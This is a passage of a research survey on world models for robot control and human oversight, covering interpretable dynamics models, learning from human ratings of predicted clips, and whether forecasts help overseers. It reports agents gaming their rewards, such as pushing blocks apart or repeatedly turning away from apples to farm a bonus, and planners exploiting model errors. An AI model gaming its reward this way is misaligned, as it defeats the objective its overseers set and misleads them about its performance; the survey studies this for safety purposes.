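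*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much generated video helps a reward model pick the best of five short action sequences. The model chose correctly 30.0 percent of the time from the starting image, the instruction and the actions alone, 33.1 percent with generated video added, and 50.5 percent with video of the real execution. The generated video lacked most of the information needed for the choice.

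They then trained an "auditor" on cases where the predicted score was high but the real execution was poor. A new trajectory replaces an existing training example only if its predicted advantage is large enough and the auditor rates the risk as low. The policy trained on the selected examples succeeded 76.25 percent of the time, 3 percentage points more than with the original examples, and the auditor accounted for about half of that gain. Training an auditor takes many real or simulated executions, 32,000 in this case, so it suits a developer with a good simulator better than one with a single robot. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that a strict threshold throws away useful experience, while a loose one lets in states the model can't predict.

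### How to spot exploitation

The clearest sign that a planner is exploiting the model's mistakes is that predicted return keeps rising during training while real return stalls or falls. In *WoVR*, success inside the world model could keep improving while success in the real environment lagged behind, and the gap narrowed after the developers retrained the world model. A constant gap is less worrying, since choosing the option with the highest predicted return leads to some overestimation anyway.

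Drawing the second curve requires many real trials throughout training. Ten successes in 20 trials, for example, are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. Without real trials, a builder can at least monitor the value estimates for recorded states. If they rise far above the highest recorded return, something is probably inflating them.

A widening gap can come from either the reward model or the dynamics model. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a policy collected more and more predicted reward for fitting a nut but never completed the task, because the reward model predicted success too early. A builder can tell the two causes apart by running the reward model on recordings of real failures. If it scores them as successes, a better dynamics model won't help. The generated rollouts are more likely to be the cause if it scores the failures correctly.

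Under pessimistic training, the real return should usually exceed the predicted return, because the penalised prediction is meant to be a lower bound. If the real return is lower, the uncertainty estimate has missed an error, possibly one that every model in the ensemble shares, and the overseer has reason to withdraw approval until someone finds it.

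## Choosing a form of model that people can read

One reason to build a controller from parts that people can read is that a person might find an error in a page of equations that can go unnoticed among millions of network weights when every model in an ensemble shares it. The dynamics model, the plan and the controller itself may each be readable or not, and reading each one lets an overseer do something different.

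Suppose the cup-carrying arm has a neural network as its policy and a dynamics model made of short equations. An overseer can compare the equations with known physics, correct a friction value that is too low, and calculate what a hard stop would do to the cup. But to find out whether the arm will ever stop hard, they have to run the network inside the model, one situation at a time.

If the model is a network and the policy is a written rule, such as "within 10 centimetres of the edge, move at half speed", the overseer knows in advance what the arm will do near any edge and can change the rule. But the overseer can't tell from the rule whether half speed is slow enough to keep the cup upright.

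A plan is readable only if its steps refer to things people have names for, such as the cup's position, so plans made of value-equivalent latent states are not readable. Even a readable plan applies to only one occasion.

### Equations found by regression

The best-known method for getting equations out of recordings is SINDy, short for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. An engineer draws up a library of candidate terms, such as the speed, the sine of an angle, or the force times the cosine of the angle. The model for each state variable is then

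next value = c₁ · (term 1) + c₂ · (term 2) + …

A regression finds the coefficients that best reproduce the recordings. The procedure then deletes every term with a small coefficient, refits the rest, and repeats until no remaining coefficient is small.

*SINDy-RL* (Zolman, Fasel and colleagues, 2024) used such equations as the dynamics model in a learning loop like the one described at the start. The task was to move a simulated cart so that a hanging pole swings up and balances. A neural policy that practised in the equations needed about a hundredth as many interactions with the cart itself as a model-free method did. Neural dynamics models did much worse in this comparison. The equations worked even though the true dynamics contain fractions that the library couldn't express.

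One of the learned equations is

new position = 1.000 · position + 0.010 · speed

which anyone can check, because the time step was 0.01 seconds. The equation for the pole's rotation is less reassuring. Its main term for the effect of a push is −0.142 · cos θ · force, where θ is the pole's angle, but it also has three small terms in which the effect depends on where the cart is on its rail. On a straight rail that makes no physical difference, so these terms are artefacts of the fit. Near the middle of the rail they hardly matter. At position 5, the limit the researchers set for the model, they would nearly double the effect of a push on an upright pole. A reader can discover this with a pocket calculator. In a neural model, someone would have to think of testing that position.

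The size of the library limits how well this approach scales to larger systems. With the five variables that describe the cart and pole, there are 55 possible terms up to the third power, not counting a constant. A seven-joint arm has seven angles, seven speeds and seven motor commands, which make 2,023 possible terms for each of 14 equations. Even if the model kept only 1 percent of these, it would have about 280 terms across all the equations. An engineer could check any one of them but would struggle to follow how they act together. Zolman and colleagues suggest first compressing a large state into fewer variables, but those variables may not correspond to any quantity an engineer could name.

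### Right equations and convincing wrong ones

A correct equation adds almost no error at each step, so little error compounds over a rollout. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa (2026), in *SD-DPC*, fitted equations to three simple simulated systems by scoring rollouts of three to five steps. On new recordings, no state variable was off by more than 0.0014 after 50 steps. They leave noisy recordings and libraries that lack the right candidate terms to future work.

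A wrong equation behaves differently. Suppose the arm slides a 1-kilogram tray against a constant friction of 0.2 newtons, and the engineer's equation leaves out friction:

acceleration = force / mass

If every recorded push had a force of 2 newtons and accelerated the tray at 1.8 metres per second squared, a regression without a friction term finds a mass of 1.11 kilograms. The equation fits the recordings perfectly and the mass looks plausible. But for a push of 1 newton, the equation predicts an acceleration of 0.9 when the true value is 0.8, so its predicted position is off by 5 centimetres after one second and 20 centimetres after two. The rollout is smooth and follows a textbook law, so an overseer has little reason to doubt it. If the equation included friction, recordings of two different forces would be enough to find both the mass and the friction, and the model would then hold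 for forces nobody had recorded.

Some wrong equations fail more visibly. Zolman and colleagues found that their equations could diverge quickly, especially early in training, so they ended any rollout that left a set range. On a task with a cylinder in a flowing fluid, the worst quarter of their training runs produced poor controllers, which they attribute partly to diverging models.

Noise in the recordings can also produce wrong equations. Standard SINDy often estimates how fast each variable changes from the differences between neighbouring measurements, which magnifies noise. López, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *WSINDy for Model Predictive Control with Applications to Fusion, Drones, and Chaos*, avoid this with a version that averages over stretches of the recording. They used both versions to steer a simulated drone around a ball with a radius of 10 centimetres, 200 times at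 each noise level. When the noise reached 15 percent of a variable's normal spread, some drones using the standard equations came closer to the ball than the safe distance. From 20 percent on, drones using the standard equations collided frequently, while those using the averaging version kept larger margins. Both versions produce equations of the same kind, so people need to test the equations as well as read them.

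Even an equation that fits the data well may not describe how the system works. Gorodetskiy, Mironov and Panov (2024), in *Model-based Policy Optimization using Symbolic World Model*, used a neural network that takes data points as input and outputs a formula to fit them. The formulas resembled the true dynamics only when this network had already trained on the same environment. After such training, it recovered the exact equation of a pendulum, which is very useful to anyone who wants to understand the system, and predictions over several steps became far more accurate. However, the controller learned no faster, probably because it trained on rollouts of only one or two steps.

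### Physical parameters and physical latent states

If engineers already know the form of the equations, they can write them down and use data to estimate only the physical parameters, such as masses, lengths and friction. A person can then compare each fitted value with a measurement. Physics engines, the simulators behind many robot experiments, take this approach furthest. Bai (2026), in *VisualPatchWorld*, notes that people can inspect and edit these engines but that building them at scale is difficult.

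A robot with a camera first has to get from pixels to positions. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, propose tying parts of the latent state to physical quantities during training. One part might hold the robot's own motion, another its interactions with other agents, and a third whatever else the model needs. The training signal depends on what labels are available:

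- Where someone has measured the cup's position, the loss compares the latent value with the measurement.
- Where there is only a rough range, the loss penalises values outside it, and a smoothness term penalises sudden jumps.
- Where there are no labels, known changes to the image can help. Shifting the picture of the cup by 5 centimetres should shift the latent position by 5 centimetres, and dimming the lights should leave it unchanged.

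Peper and colleagues tested their principles on two benchmarks but call the validation lightweight. The third, unnamed part of the latent state is the weak point for oversight because nobody can read it, and a planner may depend on it as much as on the named quantities. An overseer could test for this by changing only the unnamed numbers and checking whether the chosen action changes. The named part can also become too large to read, since 30 objects in a kitchen, each with three coordinates and three speeds, make 180 numbers. A display could show only the few objects near the arm.

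### World models written as code

Language models can write a dynamics model as an ordinary program. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* by Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), a language model receives the written rules of a game and records of a few games played at random. It writes Python functions for the legal moves, the effect of each move, the score and the end of the game. Every recorded move becomes a test, and the language model uses the error messages to revise the program until the program passes all the tests or the attempts run out. A tree search then uses the program to choose moves. The method was tested on ten games, four of them newly invented, and in nine it matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that chose its moves directly.

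A program that has the right rules doesn't compound errors. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested such programs on three small worlds with known rules, including a software team's backlog and a triage queue. The programs got every state right in all 24 rollouts of 20 steps, while a language model that predicted one state at a time completed none of them without a mistake. The programs also gave exact answers for situations far outside the usual range, which a neural network trained on 10,000 transitions never did. However, exact matches are hard for a network to achieve, and the programs had the advantage of starting from a written list of rules.

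A "verified" program has passed a weaker check than the word suggests. Schwoebel and colleagues test whether the program runs and respects declared constraints, such as a queue never having a negative length. When a small language model wrote the programs, the check accepted all of them, although none had all the rules right.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives an example of objective mismatch in a model that people can read, a program for a small board game with one rule missing. The missing rule was a tie-break on the value of the remaining pieces, which settled 2.5 percent of games between random players but about half of those between competent ones. A program without this rule can get a perfect score on a test of random games. It was also right about at least 98 percent of the states its planner visited. Yet the planner that used it won 40.4 percent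 of 4,800 games against an opponent with the true rules, compared with 49.5 percent for a planner that also had the true rules.

The expected harm from a rule that the test never triggers is

cost of the missing rule in play × (1 − r)ᴺ

where r is the chance that a random game triggers the rule and N is the number of games in the test. With r = 0.025, a test of 20 games misses the rule 60 percent of the time, and a test of 100 games 8 percent of the time. Supplying more recorded examples didn't repair the program. The language models translated the rules they had been given and did not infer the missing one.

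A human reader might have done better. Someone who knows the game can read the function that decides the winner and see that it has no tie-break. But they have to compare the program with a list of rules, because nothing in the code shows that a rule is missing. For the arm, people who know how cups break would supply the list.

Code can grow longer than equations and stay readable, because programmers divide it into named functions and read only the ones they need. The subject matter limits code more than its length does. Bai's method, which writes code models for simulated control tasks, reached an average planning success of 69.0 percent, 23.5 points above the best earlier code-based method. It came close to the true physics engine on navigation and on tasks with a lot of grasping, but remained behind on pushing, where the result depends on the details of contact.

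One compromise is to make only the upper level of the controller readable. Xu and Fekri (2021), in *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming*, describe a method that learns logical rules for what each subgoal requires and what follows from it, while conventional learned policies carry out the movements. The method used data 30 to 40 percent more efficiently than earlier methods. People have to supply the vocabulary, such as "has the red key", and the environment has to output which statements are true. An overseer can check the order of the steps but not the movements within each step.

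### Controllers short enough to read

The policy can be a short program too. Bosio and Mueller (2024), in *Synthesizing Interpretable Control Policies through Large Language Model Guided Search*, had a language model write variants of a Python controller, scored each in a simulator, and put the best ones into the next prompt. After about 10,000 programs, one run produced a controller for swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor. If the pendulum is more than 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) from upright, the program applies full force in the direction of the swing. Otherwise, it balances the pendulum with a weighted sum of angle and speed. An engineer can read the program in a minute and change the 0.5-radian threshold. The controller runs without the language model.

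Decision trees can handle more complicated tasks. Each branching point compares one variable with a threshold, and each endpoint, or leaf, holds a short formula for the action. Earlier methods trained trees with gradual decisions and turned them into yes-or-no tests afterwards, which changed the trees' behaviour. Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*, use yes-or-no tests during training, so the tree needs no conversion afterwards. On six control tasks, four of them driving, their trees matched or beat neural policies, by up to 33 percent in driving, with 300 to 600 times fewer parameters. The time needed to verify a tree grows only in proportion to its size.

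A tree with three levels of tests has 8 leaves, and one with ten levels has 1,024. A person can still explain any single decision of the larger tree by following ten comparisons. But an overseer who has to approve the controller in advance needs to predict what it will do across all situations, which is harder.

A short formula fitted to the actions of a trained neural policy can match the policy on one task and do much worse on another. For the cart and pole, Zolman and colleagues replaced a network of 4,674 parameters with formulas of at most 55 coefficients and got comparable results. For the cylinder, which the controller rotated to reduce drag, the network cut drag by 8.7 percent and the formula by only 3.7 percent. The network had learned to switch abruptly between full rotation in one direction and the other, which a smooth formula approximates badly.

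Copying a neural policy into a formula can also make the controller less safe. Daneshvar Garmroodi and Drgoňa compared two formulas, built from the same twelve terms, for steering a simulated point around a circular obstacle. They fitted one to the actions of a neural policy and trained the other directly on the task, using the learned equations. Over 500 test runs, the point never entered the obstacle under the neural policy. It did so in 0.2 percent of runs under the directly trained formula and in 60.8 percent under the copy.

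The neural policy passed so close to the obstacle that it left no margin for copying errors. Those errors also compounded. They were at most 0.08 in the states that the neural policy visited, but they led the copy into other states, where they reached 0.35. So an overseer who reads a formula copied from a network can't rely on it to predict what the network will do. If the network still moves the arm, an overseer who approves the formula has approved the wrong controller.

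The directly trained formulas are the best examples of what readability can offer. One controls two connected water tanks with six terms, and its two valve terms amount to "open the valve only when the upper tank is fuller than the lower one". Its tracking loss was about a twelfth of the neural policy's. Another controls an oscillator with three terms, few enough to prove by hand that the system settles from any starting point, as long as the controller stays within its force limits. In the obstacle task, however, the formula's final squared error was about 16 times the network's, though still small.

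### Whether readable world models would make AI systems safe

The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* makes a much larger claim for readable models. It argues that if people could perfectly read and edit the world model of a future AI system with general intelligence, that would be enough to make the system safe, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. The main problem it addresses is that people care about things in the world, whereas training signals usually measure something easier to observe. For example, a reward for a camera image of an upright cup can also be earned by holding a photograph of a cup in front of the camera. With a readable world model, a developer could find the part that represents the cup itself and use it to define the goal. They could also discard the old policy and train a new one on the model.

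The essay gives two reasons to expect such a model to be readable. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that efficient learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts reflect how the world is organised. The second is that many parts of an AI system would need to use its world model, so the information in it should have a consistent format that researchers could decode all at once.

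The essay also reports evidence against this. When researchers edited a language model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there, but didn't mention it when prompted about Rome. The model did not seem to store the fact in one place where the rest of the model could use it. The essay suggests, as a prediction rather than a finding, that a unified world model may appear only in more capable systems.

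The argument also depends on the word "perfectly". The board-game program was completely readable but still lost because it was missing one rule. A new policy trained on a readable but slightly wrong model could also exploit the model's errors.

People usually object that requiring a model to be readable makes it less capable. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of world models for language agents, describes a trade-off between learned models, which are faithful but hard to verify, and programs, which are verifiable but have to be built for each environment. Schwoebel and colleagues restrict their approach to worlds whose rules someone can write down and leave pixel-based worlds to learned models. Gorodetskiy and colleagues say their method can't handle a seven-joint arm or a humanoid robot unless the problem can be split into simpler ones.

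The experiments support this reply only for some tasks. Readable controllers did better than networks on the water tanks and in some of the driving tasks, about as well on the cart and pole, and worse on the cylinder. Using a readable controller seems to reduce performance little when a few named variables describe the situation, and much more when the outcome depends on contact, abrupt switching or raw images. The reply is also weaker against the essay than against the methods in this section, because the essay proposes decoding whatever a capable model has learned, without restricting its form.

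If a robot needs a neural model to act well, a readable model can still check its plans. Bai found that running a shortlist of promising plans through the true physics engine closed most of the remaining gap on pushing tasks. An overseer could similarly use a neural model to search through thousands of plans and a readable model of the cup, the hand and the table edge to check the best few. Two models of such different kinds are less likely to share errors. The readable model would have to cover only the ways the arm can do harm, which are far fewer than the things the neural model has to predict.

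## Showing people predicted futures and learning from their judgements

Almost anyone can watch a clip of a robot carrying a cup and point to where it goes wrong, even though few people could write a formula for carrying a cup carefully. A world model can produce such clips before the robot moves. Developers can use people's ratings of the clips to train a controller, and an overseer can watch a clip before deciding whether to let the controller act. Both uses depend on the clips resembling what would really happen and on people judging them well.

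### How ReQueST learns from hypothetical behaviour

A reward model is a learned function that predicts how a person would score a situation. Developers need one when nobody can write the reward down. To learn what bad behaviour looks like, it needs examples, and normally the robot has to misbehave to supply them. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced a method called ReQueST that takes the examples from a dynamics model instead:

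1. Record the environment without any rewards, and train a dynamics model on the recordings.
2. Search the model for a hypothetical trajectory that would be useful to ask about.
3. Show it to a person, who labels each step good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Train the reward model, an ensemble of four networks, to predict these labels. Each label carries a fixed reward.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the person is satisfied, then plan with the dynamics model and the reward model together.

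In step 2, the search looks for the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

where p(τ) is the probability that the dynamics model gives to the trajectory, J measures how useful a label would be, and λ sets how realistic the trajectory has to be. ReQueST runs the search with four versions of J. One favours trajectories on which the four networks disagree, and another favours trajectories unlike any that the person has already labelled. A third looks for the lowest predicted reward, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour. The last looks for the highest predicted reward, as a planner would, so the person sees what the planner would go for while there is still time to object.

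In a simple navigation task, for example, an agent had to reach a target region on a square map. The first demonstrations ran up and to the right, so the reward model gave its highest scores to the far corner, well past the target. Searches for high reward therefore went to that corner. Once those points were labelled "neutral", later searches settled on the target.

The same task also had a trap. The agent started in one corner during training and in the opposite corner, close to the trap, during the test. ReQueST's reward model detected every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one. Two comparison methods collected judgements only on trajectories the agent had followed in training. They learned about none of the unsafe states, and their agents had a failure rate of 75 percent.

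That experiment provides little evidence about learned models, however. Reddy and colleagues wrote the dynamics by hand, each query was a single jump to any point on the map, and a program supplied the labels. ReQueST outperformed the other methods because its queries covered places the agent hadn't visited. When the test started from the same corner as the training, it did no better than they did.

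Their other sequential task, a driving game seen from above, did use a model learned from images. Even with a high λ, the search produced clips that people could not have understood, so the researchers had to start each clip from a real recorded image and restrict how far it could depart from the model's predictions. Strictly feasible clips worked best in the driving game, whereas the navigation task could only be learned with jumps that were impossible in reality. Unfamiliar situations are worth asking about because the recordings contain few like them, but that also means the model is likely to render them poorly.

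### The test with human raters

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people in a first-person 3D world. The agent had to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that the agent opened by stepping on a button. In one version of the world, the floor ended in a cliff. Each version came in three sizes, and the smaller ones left less room for error.

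Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the world while trying to stay safe, which produced about 15,000 recordings for the dynamics model. Rating took only 10 hours. Contractors drew a curve under each clip with the mouse to show how well the agent was doing at every moment, rather than choosing labels. They rated 500 clips of random behaviour, then 200 that the search had chosen for high or low predicted reward. To control the agent, the planner compared 128 random action sequences of 100 steps, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and planned again.

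Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than training a standard model-free agent, which fell off more than 900 times even in the best case before it learned not to. All of ReQueST's falls in training were mistakes the contractors made while recording. But the ReQueST agent ate only two of the three apples on average, while the model-free agent ate all three. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes.

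In the other version of the world, the distance between two red blocks determined the environment's reward, and touching a block counted as unsafe. The model-free agent learned to push the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high, and it barely did the task. ReQueST got its reward from the learned reward model, so it gained nothing by moving the blocks, and it was the only method that could do the task.

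When Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained an unsafe state and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before. This is encouraging for tasks where recording unsafe states would mean breaking things. But it probably worked because raters marked the agent down as soon as it came near the edge, and some accidents happen without such a warning. The researchers give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where safe turns into unsafe almost instantly. They suggest recording drops with plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises.

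The dynamics model was the weakest part. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long rollouts sometimes became a jumble of colours, even though the model was trained to predict up to 150 steps ahead. A model trained on 100,000 recordings still had these faults to some extent, so the researchers suspect the model's design more than a lack of data.

The researchers had also hoped to find out whether an agent was safe by running it inside the model before deployment, which is the test an overseer would most want to run. The model was not accurate enough for that and did not reliably stay coherent for a full 900-step episode, though it could supply 50-step clips for people to rate. It was also useful for finding faults afterwards. When an agent turned away from an apple in plain view, the researchers looked at the rollouts the planner had rejected and found one that did go to the apple, but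 the reward model hadn't responded to it.

### Judging events that cannot happen

A drifting rollout can be hard to judge. The contractors had instructions to treat a half-visible apple as absent, to treat an apple that vanished and came back as a new one, and to give a score of 0 when the picture was too distorted to follow. A view of a blank wall also scored 0, while a view too close to the edge scored −10. The reward model could therefore rate a rollout as harmless if the picture became too distorted just before a fall, and a planner would prefer that rollout to one that showed the edge clearly. Rahtz and colleagues don't report that this happened. Letting raters answer "cannot tell" would prevent it, because the planner could then treat such a rollout as MOReL treats its HALT state.

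Clear pictures can mislead raters too. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, describe a maze in which one rollout reaches the goal in seven steps and another in three, by passing through a wall. A person who has to say which is better at the task may choose the shortcut, and training on that answer would reinforce the model's mistake. They propose asking which rollout is more realistic and using the answers to correct the dynamics model itself. The probability that a person finds rollout A more realistic than rollout B is modelled as

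1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(B) − ℓ(A)))

where ℓ is the log-probability that the dynamics model gives to a rollout. Training adjusts the model so that the rollouts people find realistic become more probable.

A comparison carries much less information than a recording. Models that learned only from comparisons needed a million of them to match or beat models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. At five seconds each, a million comparisons would take a person almost 1,400 hours. Repairing an existing model takes far fewer. RENEW chooses starting points where the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. In a 10-by-10 maze, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correct predictions from 87.6 to 97.2 percent. They would take a person a little over two hours at the same speed. With randomly chosen starting points, the share rose to 93.2 percent. In the puzzle game Sokoban, random selection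 made the model worse, apparently because the training overwrote predictions that had been right.

A program that knew the true next state, rather than a person, made every comparison in these experiments, and each comparison covered a single step. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and ensemble disagreement, but not whether a planner stopped exploiting the model. They argue that people will do well at this task because people can easily spot gross violations of physics, and they cite WorldModelBench, a benchmark in which 67,000 human annotations showed that people judge such violations reliably. That is plausible when the model predicts that a cup will pass through a table. But if the model wrongly predicts that the cup will stop just short of the edge, the clip breaks no law of physics, and a person comparing it with a clip of the cup falling cannot tell which is true.

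### Letting people drive inside the model

ReQueST keeps the rater waiting while it searches for clips, retrains and searches again. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, replace the search with a person who plays the driving game inside the learned model for a few minutes, occasionally crashing on purpose. A person then compares pairs of clips from these sessions and says whether each clip is safe. In experiments with real users, this took much less computation than other ways of generating clips and sometimes led to better driving.

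The reasons people give change the training target. If the person prefers a clip because the other one is unsafe, the target probability for the preferred clip can be 1. If both are safe and the person simply likes one better, it can be 0.75. The reward model fits a target μ exactly when the two clips' predicted returns differ by

ln(μ / (1 − μ))

which is about 1.1 for a target of 0.75. For a target of 1 there is no finite answer, so training keeps pushing the returns apart. In this way, safety comes to outweigh speed. Kazantzidis and colleagues found that the reasons could make driving significantly safer, though sometimes at the expense of performance or of another kind of safety. In the version with a single safety question, two unsafe clips get a target of 0.5, which would count a spilled drop and a broken cup as equally bad. A version with several ranked reasons avoids this.

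Leaving out the search also removes a safeguard. A person driving inside the model tries the dangers that people would think of, while ReQueST's search for high predicted reward finds behaviour that the reward model overrates, including strange behaviour. A planner may find the same behaviour. A developer could combine the two methods by starting with a person's driving and finishing with one or two rounds of search.

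### A reward model that predicts well and plans badly

A reward model is trained to predict ratings but used to choose actions, so objective mismatch can arise a second time. Rahtz and colleagues found that their reward models' error on held-out ratings was a relatively poor guide to how well the agent performed. They attribute this partly to the rated clips not covering the situations the agent later got into, and partly to raters being unable to judge distances consistently in blurry pictures. They ended up choosing the reward model's settings by trying out agents in the real environment, which they point out is not possible where safety matters.

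Simple arithmetic shows how large the gap can be. If the dynamics model is perfect, then for any controller

predicted return − true return = 1/(1 − γ) × average of [predicted reward − true reward]

where the average is over the situations that this controller visits. Suppose one in 1,000 rated moments shows the cup balanced half over the table's edge. People would score it −10, but the reward model predicts 1 and is right about everything else. Its average error over the ratings is only 0.011. A planner that finds this situation can hold the cup there at every step, and with γ = 0.99 it expects a return of 100 and gets −1,000. A low error on the ratings protects against this only if the ratings cover what the planner will do, which is why the rounds of searching matter.

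The 3D agent similarly exploited its reward, though the fault was in a rule that people had written. Raters scored the agent by its distance from an apple, so the best policy would have been to stand next to one forever. To prevent this, the researchers added a bonus of 100 whenever a high predicted reward suddenly dropped, as it does when the agent eats an apple and the apple disappears. The agent sometimes earned the bonus by walking up to an apple and turning sharply away, which it could do repeatedly.

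In *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning*, Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) built a reward model that people can read. Experienced pilots recognise good flying but can't always explain it, so the method needs only judgements of which of two simulated flights is better. It estimates a score for each flight from these comparisons, then builds a decision tree that sorts individual moments by features such as altitude and distance. The reward at each leaf is the average score of the flights that passed through it, weighted by the time they spent there. To grow the tree, the method adds whichever feature test most reduces the number of wrongly predicted comparisons, and it afterwards prunes tests that contribute little. The planner, PETS, plans about 10 seconds ahead using a dynamics ensemble trained beforehand on 100,000 random transitions.

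They compared trees with neural reward models on three tasks, using 1,000 comparisons over 200 flights. The table gives the median loss of return compared with planning on the true reward, as a percentage of the loss from flying at random:

| Task | Neural reward model | Reward tree |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a straight flight path | 0% | 12% |
| Chase an erratic aircraft | −3% | 4% |
| Approach a runway | 1.4% | 5% |

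The negative figure means the planner did slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one. On the first and third tasks, the trees predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks but still led to worse flying. This is another example of objective mismatch, although the differences are small.

The best tree for the chase had 17 leaves. It identified the exact altitude, 50, below which the true reward drops sharply. Bewley and colleagues could trace the low reward there to 30 moments in four flights and to 49 comparisons, all of which had gone against the flight that went too low. But the tree treated all distances below 43.3 from the other aircraft the same, although the true reward favours a distance of 20. An engineer who saw this would know to ask for more comparisons of close flying.

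Such a tree shows an overseer what the planner is optimising for, but not what the aircraft will do. Eight of 500 test flights went below the safe altitude even though the tree penalised doing so. The comparisons came from programs that scored flights by a known formula, sometimes with deliberate errors. Performance held up until about 20 percent of the answers were wrong, which is promising, but disagreements among real pilots may be less random.

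### Explaining a failure with a picture of what should have been

Singh and colleagues made the coffee-making robot fail by altering its kitchen in four ways. For each failure, all 70 participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 of them also saw one of the backward model's pictures next to each snapshot. Everyone then chose which of four objects had caused the failure and which of four descriptions matched what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

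| Change to the kitchen | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An object the robot needed was moved | 86% | 33% |
| An object the robot needed was blocked | 62% | 27% |
| An object the robot needed was missing | 84% | 42% |
| An object the robot did not need was missing | 27% | 3% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

The difference was statistically significant for every change. People who saw the pictures also reported less mental effort and were more satisfied with the explanations. They took about as long as the others, roughly three and a half minutes per failure.

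These effects are large, but the robot had trained in a single unchanging kitchen. The generated picture of what it needed was more or less a picture of that kitchen, so participants could look for the difference. The other group never saw a generated picture. Showing a third group a photograph of the original kitchen would have shown how much of the benefit came from the world model. The researchers also identified the moment when the robot went wrong and included it among the four snapshots, whereas overseers would have to find that moment themselves.

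The participants with pictures also reported more trust in the system. Singh and colleagues count this as a success, but everyone in the study had just watched the robot fail four times. An explanation that helps people find faults should perhaps make them warier of a robot this brittle. The study did not measure whether people's trust matched the system's reliability.

### Reading the knowledge in a value function

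A model-free controller has no rollouts to show, but its value estimates may still reveal something about what it has learned. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied a model-free agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft. They changed one detail of a situation at a time and observed how the predicted return changed. For example, a diamond is worth something only to an agent that has an iron pickaxe. If the value network has learned this rule, then among the four combinations of having or lacking a diamond and an iron pickaxe in the situation, the one with both should have the highest value. It did in 95.6 percent of 3,483 situations, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. Similar tests gave 87.7 percent for iron, which takes a stone pickaxe, and 99.3 percent for a plant that can be eaten only when ripe.

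The tests also showed that the network took a shortcut, using the agent's inventory to estimate how much reward was left in the game. Giving an agent the inventory from late in an episode lowered the predicted return in 89 percent of cases, even when everything else indicated that the episode had just begun.

A worse problem was that the agent walked into lava, which ended 69 percent of its episodes. Dying in lava carried no penalty, while an agent that starved gradually lost 0.1 in reward for each point of health. In 72 percent of the lava deaths, the predicted return just before the last step was negative. When the researchers trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and also did better at the two hardest tasks. Anyone who watched a few episodes would have noticed the lava deaths, but the predicted returns help to explain them and indicate that the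 reward should be fixed.

The evidence from Naderi and colleagues supports the claim that the network has learned which combinations of things lead to reward. They call this an implicit world model, but they don't show that anyone could extract a forecast of the next ten steps from it. The method also depends on a person who knows the rules and thinks of the right question, and it worked poorly for common materials such as stone. They did not run a user study. The method could still be useful for a controller like Dreamer, whose critic supplies most of the predicted return and whose estimates are otherwise unexplained. An overseer could edit the camera image to put the cup closer and closer to the table's edge. If the critic's value doesn't fall, it hasn't learned that edges are dangerous.

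### Whether seeing a forecast makes people better overseers

Showing forecasts to an overseer may not help them stop more dangerous plans, because the planner has already used the same forecasts to choose its plan. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate plans would break the cup, and the model correctly predicts the breakage for 95 of them. If the reward penalises breakage heavily, the planner rejects those 95. Any dangerous plan that reaches the overseer must be one of the other five, and its forecast wrongly shows the cup arriving intact, so the forecast doesn't help the overseer catch it.

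A forecast from the planner's model is therefore most useful for harms that the reward leaves out, such as coming too close to a person's hand. For harms that the reward covers, the overseer needs a forecast from a different model, or knowledge of the scene that the planner's model lacks.

Much depends on how people respond to a wrong forecast. They may over-rely on it, accepting it even when they have reason to question it. Researchers have long studied over-reliance in other settings, such as pilots' use of automated aids. A convincing clip of an intact cup could make an overseer less careful than no clip at all, and in Chen and colleagues' test, the hallucinated clips tended to look better than the others.

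None of the user experiments described above measures how often a person catches a wrong forecast. In the study by Singh and colleagues, participants explained failures that had already happened. In the studies by Rahtz and colleagues and by Kazantzidis and colleagues, people rated clips for training and never had to approve or stop a plan. These studies show that people can teach a controller through predicted clips and can diagnose a failure with generated pictures, but they aren't evidence that forecasts make approval safer.

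A suitable experiment would ask people to approve or stop a series of plans, some of them harmful. One group would see no forecasts, and another would see a mix of correct and wrong ones. The researchers would report separately how many harmful plans people stopped when the forecast was correct and when it was wrong. For example, if people stopped 60 percent of harmful plans without a forecast, 95 percent with a correct one and 20 percent with a wrong one, forecasts would help only when fewer than about 47 percent of the harmful plans came with a wrong forecast. Randomly drawn plans would probably meet that condition easily, but plans selected by a planner might not, so the experiment has to use the planner's choices.

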